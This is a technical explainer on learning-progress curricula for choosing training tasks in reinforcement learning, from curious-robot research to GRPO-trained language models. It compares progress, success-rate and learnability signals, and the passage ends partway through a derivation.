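# Learning progress as a signal for choosing training tasks in reinforcement learning, and how far it scales

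## Tasks, success rates and what a training curriculum can save

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Many agents now train on a large set of tasks, and a curriculum is the rule that decides which task comes next. The simplest rule, uniform sampling, draws every task equally often. A learning-progress curriculum gives more practice to tasks on which the agent's results have recently been changing. The idea comes from research on curiosity in robots, and engineers have since applied it to game-playing agents and to language models that learn to solve mathematics problems.

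The main reason to use such a rule is to save computation. Every attempt uses some, and an agent usually learns little from attempting a task that is far beyond it or that it already performs perfectly. How much computation a curriculum can save depends on how the tasks relate to one another, and for some sets of tasks it saves none.

### An agent that collects items

In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues trained an agent to obtain items on command in the block-building game Minecraft. We use a simplified version as a running example. To mine stone, the agent needs a wooden pickaxe, which it makes from wood. To mine iron it needs a stone pickaxe, and to mine a diamond it needs an iron one. Obtaining each item is a separate task, such as "obtain wood" or "obtain a diamond".

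The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. In current systems the policy is a neural network that gives each possible action a probability, and training adjusts the network's parameters. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task; OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introduction to reinforcement learning, lists "trajectory" and "episode" as other names for it. The reward here is binary: 1 if the agent holds the requested item before time runs out, 0 otherwise. It is also sparse, because most of what the agent does earns no feedback, so an agent that digs to within one block of a diamond scores the same 0 as one that stands still.

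A goal-conditioned agent uses a single policy for every task and receives the current goal as part of its input. This avoids training a separate network for each item, but Kanitscheider and colleagues point out that the agent often gets no reward for lucky discoveries. If it stumbles on how to make a stone pickaxe while the goal is "obtain wood", it gets no reward for the pickaxe. With 100 equally frequent goals, such a discovery is rewarded only one time in a hundred.

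Policy-gradient methods turn rewards into changes in the network. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, writes the general form of the update, which for present purposes is:

change in θ ∝ A × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and π(a | s) for the probability of taking action a in situation s. The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The advantage A measures how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that situation. Training makes the action more likely when A is positive and less likely when it is negative.

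A simple way to estimate the advantage is to subtract an average reward, called a baseline, from the reward the rollout earned. If the agent obtains stone in 10% of its attempts, a success gets an advantage of 0.9 and a failure gets −0.1. Lambert explains that subtracting such a baseline reduces the noise in the updates without changing their expected direction. Noise is a particular problem with sparse rewards, because the returns are scattered between 0 and 1.

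If every attempt at the diamond fails, the average is 0, so each advantage is 0 and the diamond task contributes nothing to the update. In this sense, a task can be too hard to learn from. The agent may run a million rollouts of it without improving, unless something it learns from other tasks leads to a first success.

### Success and progress

Write p(m, t) for the success probability of task m at point t in training: the true chance that the current policy solves m in one attempt. Nobody observes this number directly. What a training system has is the success rate, the share of n sampled attempts that succeeded:

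p̂(m, t) = successes / n

Learning progress is a change in success probability over a stated stretch of training. For choosing what to practise next, the relevant stretch lies in the future. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, define it as performance after some number of further curriculum decisions minus performance now. In the notation used here, with Δ for the length of the stretch:

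LP(m, t) = p(m, t + Δ) − p(m, t)

A curriculum cannot look up p(m, t + Δ) before the training has happened. Most methods therefore use the recent change in its place:

estimated LP(m, t) = p̂(m, t) − p̂(m, t − Δ)

Suppose the agent made a stone pickaxe in 4 of 50 attempts at one checkpoint and in 13 of 50 at the next. Its success rate rose from 0.08 to 0.26, so estimated learning progress is 0.18. A curriculum that now favours the stone pickaxe relies on the rise continuing. Pappalardo and colleagues give several reasons why it may not. The measurements are noisy and may be stale, and they describe an earlier policy, which may have responded to practice differently from the current one. For a task with no successes, the recent change is zero whether the task is hopeless or about to become learnable.

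Absolute learning progress drops the sign:

estimated ALP(m, t) = | p̂(m, t) − p̂(m, t − Δ) |

If success at collecting saplings falls from 45 in 50 to 36 in 50 while the agent is working underground, estimated learning progress is −0.18 and absolute learning progress is 0.18. A rule that favours high absolute learning progress would send the agent back to practise collecting saplings, whereas a rule based on the signed value would not. The reason for using the absolute value is that practice will probably help with a skill the agent is forgetting.

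### Task choice as a bandit problem

Once each task has a score, the curriculum still has to choose among them. The standard model for this choice is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown average payouts and can learn about each one only by playing it. Always playing the machine that looks best risks missing a better one that had a bad start, while playing them all equally wastes money on the poor ones. In a curriculum, each task or category of tasks is an arm, and the payout is some measure of how much the agent learned from practising it. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to language models. It keeps a running score for each category, mixes in each new payout with a fixed weight so that old results fade, and samples high-scoring categories more often without excluding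 the rest. Old results have to fade because the bandit is non-stationary, meaning that payouts change over time. The agent may have learned a great deal from a task last week and have nothing left to learn from it now. The model is a loose fit in one respect, because it assumes that playing one machine does not affect the others. In a curriculum, practising one task can affect progress on another, as when learning to mine stone changes the agent's prospects for mining iron.

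### Language models and checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies the same machinery to a language model. The task is a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question or a piece of code with tests. A rollout is one complete written answer, and the reward is typically 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails. A widely used training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples a group of answers to the same problem and scores each against the group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the advantage of answer i as:

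Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Generating those eight answers uses computation but gives the model no reward signal from that problem.

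### A chain of 100 tasks

Kanitscheider and colleagues describe the case in which a curriculum should beat uniform sampling by the widest margin. There are N tasks in a row, and an agent that has mastered one can learn the next but not the one after. At any moment exactly one unmastered task is learnable, and uniform sampling uses 1/N of its rollouts on it. If the agent needs some minimum number of rollouts per update on a task to learn it, uniform sampling needs batches N times as large as a curriculum that samples only the learnable task.

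Suppose the chain has N = 100 tasks, and mastering each one takes 200 updates with 50 rollouts of that task per update. A curriculum that always picks the right task uses 10,000 rollouts per task and 1 million for the whole chain. Under uniform sampling, each update needs 5,000 rollouts to include 50 useful ones. When the agent has mastered 50 tasks, for example, 2,500 of those rollouts go to tasks it can already do, 50 to the task it can learn, and 2,450 to tasks still out of reach. Uniform sampling therefore takes 100 million rollouts for the whole chain, 100 times as many as the curriculum. Kanitscheider and colleagues regard this factor of N as a minimum, since rollouts on unlearnable tasks may also add noise to the update.

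That calculation assumes the curriculum knows which task is learnable, but a real curriculum has to discover this. Pappalardo and colleagues' basic learning-progress curriculum allocates 80% of its sampling by score and spreads the other 20% evenly. On the chain, if the 80% always went to the learnable task, the saving would still be about 80-fold. But a newly unlocked task has no record of progress, so at first it gets only its share of the even 20%, or one rollout in 500. With 50 rollouts per update and a 5% chance of success per attempt, the first success takes about 200 updates on average, which is as long as mastering a task takes. If the other 80% stays on mastered tasks during this search, the saving drops to about 45-fold, which is still large but less than half the theoretical gain.

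Training only on the final task is much worse than uniform sampling. *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) states that a staged curriculum beats it when learning each stage from the one before takes less training in total than learning the target from scratch. This is close to a definition, but it shows where very large savings come from. Suppose a task has five steps and the untrained policy gets each right one time in ten. These chances multiply, so a fully correct attempt turns up about once in 100,000 rollouts. If each stage instead adds one step to what the agent already does reliably, a correct attempt at each stage turns up about once in ten rollouts, which adds up to about 50 rollouts for the five stages.

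### When the chain is a poor description

The factor of N assumes that each task unlocks only the next one, that rollouts on every other task are worthless, and that mastered tasks stay mastered without rehearsal. It also assumes that mastering a task gives the agent at least an occasional success on the next. Kanitscheider and colleagues call this a key requirement. A goal-conditioned agent may not meet it, because an unfamiliar goal can trigger random behaviour instead of the nearest known skill.

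If we drop the assumption that only one task is learnable at a time, a rule of thumb is that perfect selection improves on uniform sampling by a factor of at most 1/f, where f is the share of tasks that are learnable now. With 25 learnable tasks out of 100, the factor is at most 4.

In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied uniform sampling on tasks that build on one another, training language models to multiply two numbers of equal length. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained only on 5-digit problems, stayed at zero accuracy for all 1,000 updates. When training drew lengths evenly from a range with small gaps, such as every length from 3 to 9 digits, the models learned the lengths in order without an explicit schedule. Accuracy on each length rose soon after accuracy on the previous one had improved. When the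 gaps were large, accuracy went through long plateaus and stayed at zero on the hardest length.

So uniform sampling can produce an easy-to-hard progression by itself. This is compatible with the 1/N argument, which concerns how many rollouts the progression takes, but Huang and colleagues' theory weakens that argument's premise that the other rollouts are wasted. In their simplified model, practice on short problems keeps improving the mechanism that longer problems need, even after success on the short ones is nearly perfect. Where that holds, estimating a curriculum's savings by counting rollouts on "learnable" tasks gives too high a figure.

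If every task is learnable from the start, f is 1 and selection can gain nothing early in training. Something like this seems to explain a negative result from Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*. They trained several language models on synthetic arithmetic and logic problems, with the same number of updates for each curriculum, and found no consistent advantage for easy-to-hard order over uniform sampling. On one set of arithmetic problems, their smallest Llama model solved 95% of the easiest training level and 39% of the hardest before any training. After GRPO, it solved 27% of much harder unseen problems with uniform sampling and 28% with the curriculum. On another set, the same model began at only 4% on the hardest training level, yet finished at 94% with either method. Even 4% may be enough to get started, since a group of eight answers will then contain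 a success more than a quarter of the time. These curricula followed a fixed order regardless of progress, so the result tells us more about ordering than about adaptive choice.

The order of training doesn't affect the total number of rollouts when tasks are independent, meaning that practice on one doesn't help with any other. If 100 such tasks each need 10,000 rollouts, any order takes 1 million, and so does uniform sampling. But a curriculum can still save rollouts when some tasks take longer than others. Suppose 99 tasks need 10,000 rollouts and one needs 100,000. Uniform sampling has to continue until the slow task has had its 100,000, by which time it has used 10 million in total. A rule that drops each task once the agent masters it uses 1.09 million. Kanitscheider and colleagues conclude that curricula help only where mastering one task makes another easier, which is right about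 order but too strong as a general claim.

In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version for language models, with no assumption about how hard the problems are or how they are distributed. Let ε be the target error rate, d the complexity of the class of models, and C a number that grows as correct answers become rarer in the starting model's output. Without a curriculum, their bound on the number of rollouts is roughly d × C / ε. When the model's own results decide which problems to concentrate on, the bound is roughly d × C + d / ε. With C at 1,000 and ε at 1%, the bounds are 100,000d and 1,100d, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The bound is lower with a curriculum because the full factor of C no longer applies to problems the model already gets right. The proof assumes that some model in the class answers every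 problem correctly. It also requires C to be finite, so the starting model must have some chance of producing a correct answer.

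## From curious robots to task choice in deep reinforcement learning

Researchers used learning progress to choose a robot's next movement long before anyone used it to choose tasks for a neural network. The first systems learned to predict what they would observe after each action, measured progress as the fall in prediction error, and used it to choose what to do next. Roboticists later turned to progress in reaching goals, which is close to the change in success probability that modern curricula track. From 2017, deep-learning researchers applied both versions to training neural networks.

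### The noise problem

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) studied agents that learn a world model, which predicts the agent's next observation from its current observation and action. Several earlier systems trained such models on random actions. Schmidhuber had already proposed instead rewarding the agent whenever the model's prediction is wrong, so that the agent seeks out situations the model predicts badly. As the model trains on these situations, its errors shrink, the reward fades, and the agent moves on to others.

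This works only where the errors can shrink. Suppose one room has a lamp that comes on at random half the time, and another has a lamp controlled by a switch. An untrained model gives each lamp a 50% chance of being on, so its squared error is 0.25 in both rooms. The error for the switched lamp falls to nearly 0 with practice. The best possible forecast for the random lamp is still 50%, so its error stays at 0.25. An agent that earns reward for errors therefore ends up in front of the random lamp, where there is nothing to learn. Researchers often call this the "noisy TV" problem, after a screen of static that such an agent would watch indefinitely.

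Schmidhuber's solution was to reward improvement. He added a second network, the confidence module, which estimates how large the world model's error will be in a given situation. In one version of the scheme, the agent's reward after each step is the drop in that estimate:

curiosity reward = estimated error before the update − estimated error after the update

For the random lamp, the estimate settles at 0.25 and the reward goes to zero. For the switched lamp, the rewards add up to about 0.25 while the model learns the rule, and then they stop. These rewards measured the change in expected prediction error. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, used them to train the agent to choose movements that would earn as much reward as possible over time.

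Schmidhuber tested the idea in a small artificial world with 100 states, some of which reacted predictably and some at random. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to 10 times faster than when the agent explored at random, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where the model could still improve. The experiment compared this agent only with random exploration, so it doesn't show how much of the gain depended on rewarding improvement rather than error.

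### Measuring progress region by region

A physical robot never receives exactly the same sensor readings twice, and it switches between very different activities. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) points out that a robot rewarded whenever its error is lower than it was a moment ago will keep switching activities. If its average error is 0.6 when it tries to grip objects and 0.1 when it looks at a wall, its error drops by 0.5 each time it turns from gripping to the wall, although it has learned nothing. Progress therefore has to be measured within one kind of activity, and nobody gives the robot a list of kinds in advance.

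Their algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, builds the list as it goes:

1. The robot stores each experience as a record of its sensor readings, its action and the readings that followed.
2. All records start in a single region. When a region holds more than a set number of records, the algorithm cuts it in two at some value of one sensor or motor variable. It picks the cut that makes the outcomes within each part as similar as possible.
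3. Each region has its own predictor, which trains only on that region's records, and its own list of squared errors. New regions inherit the list of the region they came from.
4. To measure progress in a region, the algorithm averages roughly the last 25 errors and subtracts this from the same average as it stood 15 predictions earlier. A positive result means the error is falling.
5. To choose an action, the robot generates a set of candidates, finds the region each belongs to, and takes the candidate whose region shows the most progress. A fixed share of actions is random, so that neglected regions still receive some new data.

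Oudeyer and colleagues first tried this on a simulated two-wheeled robot in a room with a toy that responded to sound. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy. One range of pitches made the toy move at random, a second made it stand still, and a third made it jump to the robot. After about 250 exploratory actions, the robot concentrated on the third range, where the distance was always close to zero. When its predictions there stopped improving, it moved to the second, where the distance depended on its wheel speeds. It mostly avoided the range that made the toy move at random.

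In 100 repetitions, the robot's prediction error for the stationary toy levelled off about 2.6 times sooner than with random actions, and at a slightly lower value. In a typical run, random action was ahead for the first 3,000 actions, because a third of the random actions fell in the useful range while the curious robot was still practising in the easy one. Oudeyer and colleagues also ran a version that always chose the action with the largest expected error. It spent much of its time where there was nothing to learn and did worse than the progress-based robot. Schmidhuber's experiment did not include this comparison.

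The better-known test is the playground experiment. The researchers put an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could knock with its leg. The robot could turn its head, bash, and crouch to bite, and five continuous parameters controlled the details of these movements. Three yes-or-no sensors detected whether it saw an object, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of it. The robot learned to predict their readings. It received no reward for biting or bashing.

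In the run they describe in detail, the robot began with random movements and then spent a period just looking around. Next it bit in all directions, then bashed in all directions, usually with no toy in range. It went back to looking, this time around one of the toys. Later it tried biting the toy that could be bitten, and finally it tried bashing the one that could be bashed. It often succeeded at both.

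Runs on the physical robot took many hours, so the researchers recorded several thousand of its actions, trained a simulation on them, and repeated the experiment 200 times there. The full sequence, with looking first and aimless biting and bashing before successful biting and bashing, appeared in 34% of runs. Every run included a period of repeated successful biting, and 78% included a period of repeated successful bashing. The playground experiment did not compare the rule with another method, so it provides no estimate of how much practice the rule saved.

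### From predictions to goals

Better prediction does not necessarily make a robot more capable. *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2013) gives the example of a robot that learns ten ways to push a ball forward when it could have learned to push it in ten directions. An arm with 15 joints can put its hand in the same place in countless ways, and a robot that seeks progress in prediction may keep exploring them all. Exploring movements also becomes harder with more joints because the number of possible movements grows very quickly, whereas the positions the hand can reach on a flat surface still need only two coordinates.

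Baranes and Oudeyer therefore had the robot choose goals. Their system, SAGG-RIAC, picks a target such as a hand position, and a separate learning procedure tries to reach it. In the arm experiments, competence at a goal is:

competence = −(distance left at the end) / (distance at the start)

If the target is 40 cm away and the hand stops 10 cm short, competence is −0.25. A perfect reach scores 0, and an attempt that ends further away than it began scores −1. As in the 2007 algorithm, the system gradually divides the space into regions, but these are now regions of goals. It scores each region by how much competence has changed over the last ζ attempts there:

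interest = | sum of competence over the older half − sum over the newer half | / ζ

Suppose ζ is 20, the older ten attempts average −0.6 and the newer ten average −0.4. The sums are −6 and −4, so interest is 0.1. (Dividing by ζ rather than by the ten attempts in each half makes this half the difference between the averages, which doesn't matter because the same factor applies to every region.)

The vertical bars make this a form of absolute learning progress, which would send the robot back to old goals after, for example, damage to part of its body. In 70% of cases, the system subtracts the lowest interest of any region from every region's interest, draws a region with probability proportional to the result, and picks a random goal inside it. In 20%, it picks a goal from anywhere. In the remaining 10%, it chooses a region by interest and sets a goal near the attempt with the lowest competence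 there. The 20% share is necessary because the subtraction gives the least interesting region no chance of being drawn under the 70% rule.

They compared four methods on the simulated 15-joint arm, with 15 runs of each. When the arm could reach nearly all the goals on offer, choosing goals by progress gave the most accurate reaching, followed by choosing goals at random and then by making random joint movements. The older approach, which chose joint movements by progress in prediction, did worst. This is good evidence for measuring progress on the skill the robot is supposed to improve.

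SAGG-RIAC's advantage over random goals grew when most goals were out of reach. With a goal space 100 times the reachable area, random goals were nearly useless, and SAGG-RIAC was the only method that learned efficiently. But at 400 and 900 times the reachable area, it did worse than random joint movements, and Baranes and Oudeyer conclude that a person still has to set approximate limits on the goals. The system can't measure progress in a region until it has made some attempts there, and in a huge space it learns nothing from nearly all of its early attempts.

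Using the absolute value also had a side effect. Early in one run, the arm aimed almost entirely at goals it could not reach. The first regions were large and mostly unreachable, but each included a small reachable area where the arm had already done well. As the arm attempted more goals in the unreachable part, average competence in the region fell, and because of the absolute value, this fall raised the region's interest score. The problem went away once the system had divided the space more finely, since competence in a wholly unreachable region is flat.

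The method also worked on other bodies. A simulated four-legged robot, controlled through 24 numbers, learned to reach a wider range of positions than it did with the other three methods, up to three times as wide from side to side. A simulated arm learned to place a fishing rod's float more accurately than it did with random movements. On a real arm with eight joints and cheap motors whose movements were off by about 20%, the system found the limits of the reachable area within 57 goals. With the move to goals, learning progress was now being used to choose tasks.

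### Two automatic teachers in 2017

In 2017 two groups working at the same time applied learning progress to the training of neural networks. Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, treated each task as an arm of a bandit, partly following Lopes and Oudeyer's 2012 "strategic student" model of how a learner should divide its time among topics. Their networks learned from examples with known answers, not from rewards. Progress was therefore a fall in the loss, a number that is low when the network gives the correct answer a high probability. The simplest signal, prediction gain, compares the loss L on a batch of examples x just before and just after training on it:

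prediction gain = L(x, before) − L(x, after)

This takes little compute, but it brings back the noise problem. If the batch consists of random digits, one training step makes those digits slightly more probable, so the loss on them falls, but the network is no better at predicting the next set of random digits. Graves and colleagues show that, for small training steps, average prediction gain equals true progress plus a term that grows with the variance of the gradient, so if two tasks have equal true progress, the noisier one gets the higher average score.

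Self prediction gain removes this bias by measuring the change in loss on a second batch from the same task, but the estimate is noisier. Another version takes the second batch from the final target task, and a fourth takes it from a task picked at random. A fifth approximates prediction gain by the squared size of the gradient.

The other family of signals measures growth in the complexity of the network. For these, Graves and colleagues mostly used a training method that stores each weight as a probability distribution and penalizes it for departing from a reference distribution. Training should move the weights away from the reference only if this improves predictions by enough to outweigh the penalty. A rise in complexity is therefore a sign that the network has found a useful pattern, since pure noise contains none. The most successful signal in this family was gradient variational complexity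 gain, which estimates the rise from gradients.

The task-choosing algorithm, Exp3.S, keeps a weight for every task. After each batch, it divides the measured gain by the time the batch took and rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1, with the 20th and 80th percentiles of past gains as the end points. It then divides the rescaled gain by the probability of choosing that task, to compensate for rarely chosen tasks getting fewer updates, and adds a multiple of the result to the task's weight. Tasks with higher weights are chosen more often, but 5% of the sampling is always spread evenly across tasks. Each task also receives a small share of the other tasks' weights, so a task that is rarely chosen can become common again.

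The largest set had 169 tasks. A network had to read a sequence of 1 to 13 random bit patterns and reproduce it 1 to 13 times, and the target was the hardest combination, 13 patterns repeated 13 times. Training on the target alone failed completely. With gradient variational complexity gain, the network learned the target about twice as fast as with uniform sampling. It trained first on short sequences with many repeats and later on long sequences with few repeats, and its loss also fell on many tasks it was not training on at the time. Learning with prediction gain was somewhat faster than with uniform sampling. Three other signals, including the one based on squared gradient size, were much worse than uniform sampling.

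On 20 simple question-answering tasks, prediction gain clearly beat uniform sampling in speed and the number of tasks the network completed. Self prediction gain helped less, despite being unbiased, and most other signals matched uniform sampling or fell below it. Whether a curriculum helped could therefore depend on the signal, and the best signal on the first set of tasks was not the best on the second. Graves and colleagues call uniform sampling "a surprisingly strong benchmark" and suggest that the tasks on which a network is improving fastest already dominate its gradients. That would produce an implicit curriculum like the one Huang and colleagues later observed in language models.

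Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, extended the approach to reinforcement learning. A "teacher" program picks a task, the "student" network trains on it and returns a score, and the teacher records how much the score has changed since the student last practised that task. These changes have a convenient property. If scores start at zero, the changes for one task add up to its latest score, so a teacher that maximises total change also maximises the final scores. Single changes are noisy, however, and Matiisen and colleagues tried four ways to smooth them:

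- **Online** keeps a running average for each task. With the weight of 0.1 they used, an average of 0.10 followed by a new change of 0.30 becomes 0.12.
- **Naive** trains on the chosen task ten times in a row, fits a straight line to the ten scores and uses its slope as the measure of progress.
- **Window** fits a line to the last ten scores of each task, whenever they occurred, which avoids spending ten turns on a task that is going nowhere.
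- **Sampling** stores the last ten changes for each task, draws one at random from each store and trains on the task with the largest draw.

The first three also need an exploration rule, such as choosing a random task 10% of the time. Sampling explores without such a rule, because it sometimes draws a large value from a task with a mixed record.

All four teachers can rank tasks by the absolute size of the change in score. In experiments on adding decimal numbers, doing so improved nearly every variant. The tasks differed in the number of digits, up to nine, and the experiments measured how long the network took to reach 99% accuracy. When one setting controlled the maximum length of both numbers, the progress-based teachers beat uniform sampling and the best hand-designed curriculum. When the two lengths varied separately, the hand-designed curriculum was hard to beat and uniform sampling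 was competitive. The teacher in these experiments received new test scores for every task at each step. This takes little computation for addition but a lot in reinforcement learning, where each score requires new rollouts.

The reinforcement learning test used five tasks in Minecraft mazes, from a single room with a target block to four rooms separated by walls and lava. An agent that trained only on the last task made no progress, and one that sampled the tasks uniformly improved slowly. The Window teacher did about as well as a curriculum that the researchers had tuned by hand, and they report that it learned about ten times faster than uniform sampling. The tenfold figure deserves caution because it comes from three runs per method, and the researchers note in an appendix that they occasionally discarded unsuccessful runs. Those runs failed in the first room, where the agent could earn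 almost the full reward by driving backwards in circles. A penalty for reversing fixed this in most runs but not all.

### Absolute progress in deep reinforcement learning

*Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fournier, Chetouani and colleagues, 2018) used Baranes and Oudeyer's formula, almost unchanged, to choose how precise an agent had to be. The agent controlled a simulated arm with two joints and earned a reward for bringing the arm's tip close enough to a target. The four tasks required it to come within 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 or 0.05 of the target. Every 1,000 steps, the researchers tested the agent on ten targets for each task and updated its absolute progress on that task. The probability of practising a task was proportional to this progress raised to the fourth power, so a task with twice the progress of another was 16 times as likely to be practised.

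Over ten runs, agents that practised all four levels at random became better at the strictest level than agents that practised only that level. Agents that chose levels by progress did better still, practising mostly the loose levels for the first 150,000 steps and almost only the strictest by the end. Fournier and colleagues acknowledge that the levels are unusually favourable to transfer, because any movement that meets a strict requirement also meets every looser one. They also picked the fourth power after trying exponents from 0 to 8.

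Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018) moved to goals of different kinds in *CURIOUS*, training a single policy for all of them. Their robotic agent favours the goals with the highest absolute learning progress. It also uses hindsight learning, training on a rollout as though the goal it happened to reach had been the one requested, so it can learn from lucky discoveries.

Some of the goals available to such an agent may be distractions, whose outcomes it cannot affect, like the random lamp. If the agent's success at such a goal stays at 0%, or at 30% by luck, its true learning progress is zero and a progress-based rule gives it no reason to keep practising. Colas and colleagues found in their experiments that the agent worked through goals of increasing complexity and coped with distracting goals, forgetting and changes to its body.

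By this point, researchers were measuring a deep reinforcement learning agent's success at goals and using it to choose which goal the agent practised next. In 2019, the ALP-GMM method applied absolute learning progress to tasks that vary continuously, and in 2021 Kanitscheider and colleagues used learning progress to choose among Minecraft items.

### Whether people follow learning progress

Much of the robotics work began as a theory of how children develop, which raises the question of whether people choose what to practise in the same way. *Curiosity and Metacognition*, a review by Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), describes the "learning progress hypothesis". According to this hypothesis, people find progress rewarding in itself, and noticing that they are improving makes them more curious, so they keep exploring and learn more.

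The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which people choose freely among learning tasks. Ten and colleagues (2021) recorded such choices and compared mathematical models of them. The best-fitting models included learning progress, but people also used their current performance to avoid easy tasks. Under a pure progress rule, a task's current success rate would have no influence of its own. Desvaux and colleagues cite three later free-choice studies, by Leonard and colleagues (2023), Sayalı and colleagues (2023) and Poli and colleagues (2024), as further evidence that people monitor their progress when choosing goals.

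A good fit shows that people's choices vary with their progress. It is weaker evidence that they track progress itself, because someone who prefers moderately difficult tasks will often make the same choices. Experiments with trivia questions have the same ambiguity. Kang and colleagues (2009) found that people are least curious about an answer when they have no idea what it is or feel sure they know it. They may prefer intermediate difficulty, or they may expect to learn something. Metcalfe's work (2024) points towards the second explanation, because people were most curious when they judged that they were on the verge of learning the answer. Separating the two explanations requires a task on which people succeed about half the time but never improve, such as guessing coin flips. Someone who prefers intermediate difficulty should keep choosing it, while someone who follows progress should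 give it up.

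## Choosing what to measure: progress, success rate, regret or gradient size

Curricula for machines differ in what they measure. Some track whether the agent is improving at a task. Others measure only how often it succeeds now, on the assumption that an agent learns most from tasks it sometimes solves. Others try to estimate regret, the gap between the best return achievable on a task and the agent's present return. These signals often lead to the same choice of tasks, but they lead to different choices when luck limits the agent's success, and some take far more computation than others.

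Researchers use "learnability" for two of these quantities. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026), as in much of the work on game levels, it means p(1−p), which depends only on the current success probability p. *Beyond Solvability* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the expected improvement on a task from further training, which is close to learning progress. Below, "learnability score" means p(1−p).

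### Scores that need only the current success rate

The simplest option is a success-rate band, where the curriculum practises only tasks whose success rate lies between two thresholds, such as 0.1 and 0.9. Someone has to choose the thresholds, and Kanitscheider and colleagues point out that the right ones may depend on the task and the stage of training.

The learnability score, p(1−p), where p is the agent's success rate on a task, replaces the thresholds with a smooth curve that is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1 and peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) argues informally that the score is roughly the expected gain from training on the task, because the agent has a chance p of producing a success it can learn from and 1−p is the room left for improvement. The score is also the variance of a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it measures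 how inconsistent the agent is.

Chen and colleagues use the mean absolute advantage as the payout in their bandit curriculum. Larger advantages tend to mean larger policy-gradient updates, and Chen and colleagues treat the average size of the advantage as a measure of "learning gain". Under GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, this average depends only on p. In a large group of answers, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), so the advantages are:

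right answer: (1−p) / √(p(1−p))

wrong answer: −p / √(p(1−p))

A share p of the answers is right and a share 1−p is wrong. Ignoring the signs, the average is:

p × (1−p) / √(p(1−p)) + (1−p) × p / √(p(1−p)) = 2√(p(1−p))

The earlier group of eight answers had two right, so p = 0.25 and the formula gives 0.87. This matches the average absolute value of the group's advantages, two of 1.73 and six of −0.58. Chen and colleagues derive the formula and note that it peaks at p = 0.5. For this kind of reward, their "learning gain" therefore measures intermediate difficulty and ranks individual problems in the same order as the learnability score.

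The average size of the advantages leaves out the direction of each update, and updates from different answers can cancel. Suppose a faulty checker marks answers right or wrong at random, with equal probability. The advantages are then about 1 and −1, so their average size is at its maximum. But the verdicts don't depend on the answers, so the updates point in random directions and average to zero. Choosing tasks by this measure would therefore favour a task that teaches the model nothing, like the random lamp. This may not matter where checkers are reliable, and Chen and colleagues' curriculum did well on several reasoning tasks.

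### Why progress can peak at one half

In a very simple case, all these scores agree with learning progress about which task is best. Take a task with one decision, a right action and a wrong one, and a policy with a single parameter θ that picks the right action with probability:

p = sigmoid(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

The slope of this curve is dp/dθ = p(1−p). Plain gradient ascent moves θ at a speed proportional to the slope, so with a learning rate η, dθ/dt = η p(1−p). The rate of progress follows from the chain rule:

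dp/dt = (dp/dθ) × (dθ/dt) = η [p(1−p)]²

The slope appears twice because it determines both how fast θ moves and how much a given movement of θ changes p. Progress is fastest at p = 0.5, where the other scores also peak, but it falls more steeply than they do on either side. The table gives each quantity as a share of its maximum.

| Success probability | Progress, [p(1−p)]² | Learnability score, p(1−p) | Mean absolute advantage, 2√(p(1−p)) |
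|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A curriculum that samples in proportion to p(1−p) gives a task at p = 0.01 about 1/25 as much practice as a task at p = 0.5, although the harder task is improving more than 600 times more slowly. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since slow early progress on a hard task makes faster progress possible later. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the exponent in the progress formula from 2 to 1.5, which leaves the peak where it is.)

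Tzannetos, Gomes Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proved a related result. Their agent also chooses between two actions, but even the right one succeeds only with probability p*, the best success probability achievable on the task. When a basic policy-gradient method trains this agent, the expected gain from one attempt is:

2η p (1 − p/p*)

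"Gain" here means that the parameters move closer to their ideal values. When p* = 1, the formula is proportional to p(1−p), so it matches the change in θ in the example above, not the change in p.

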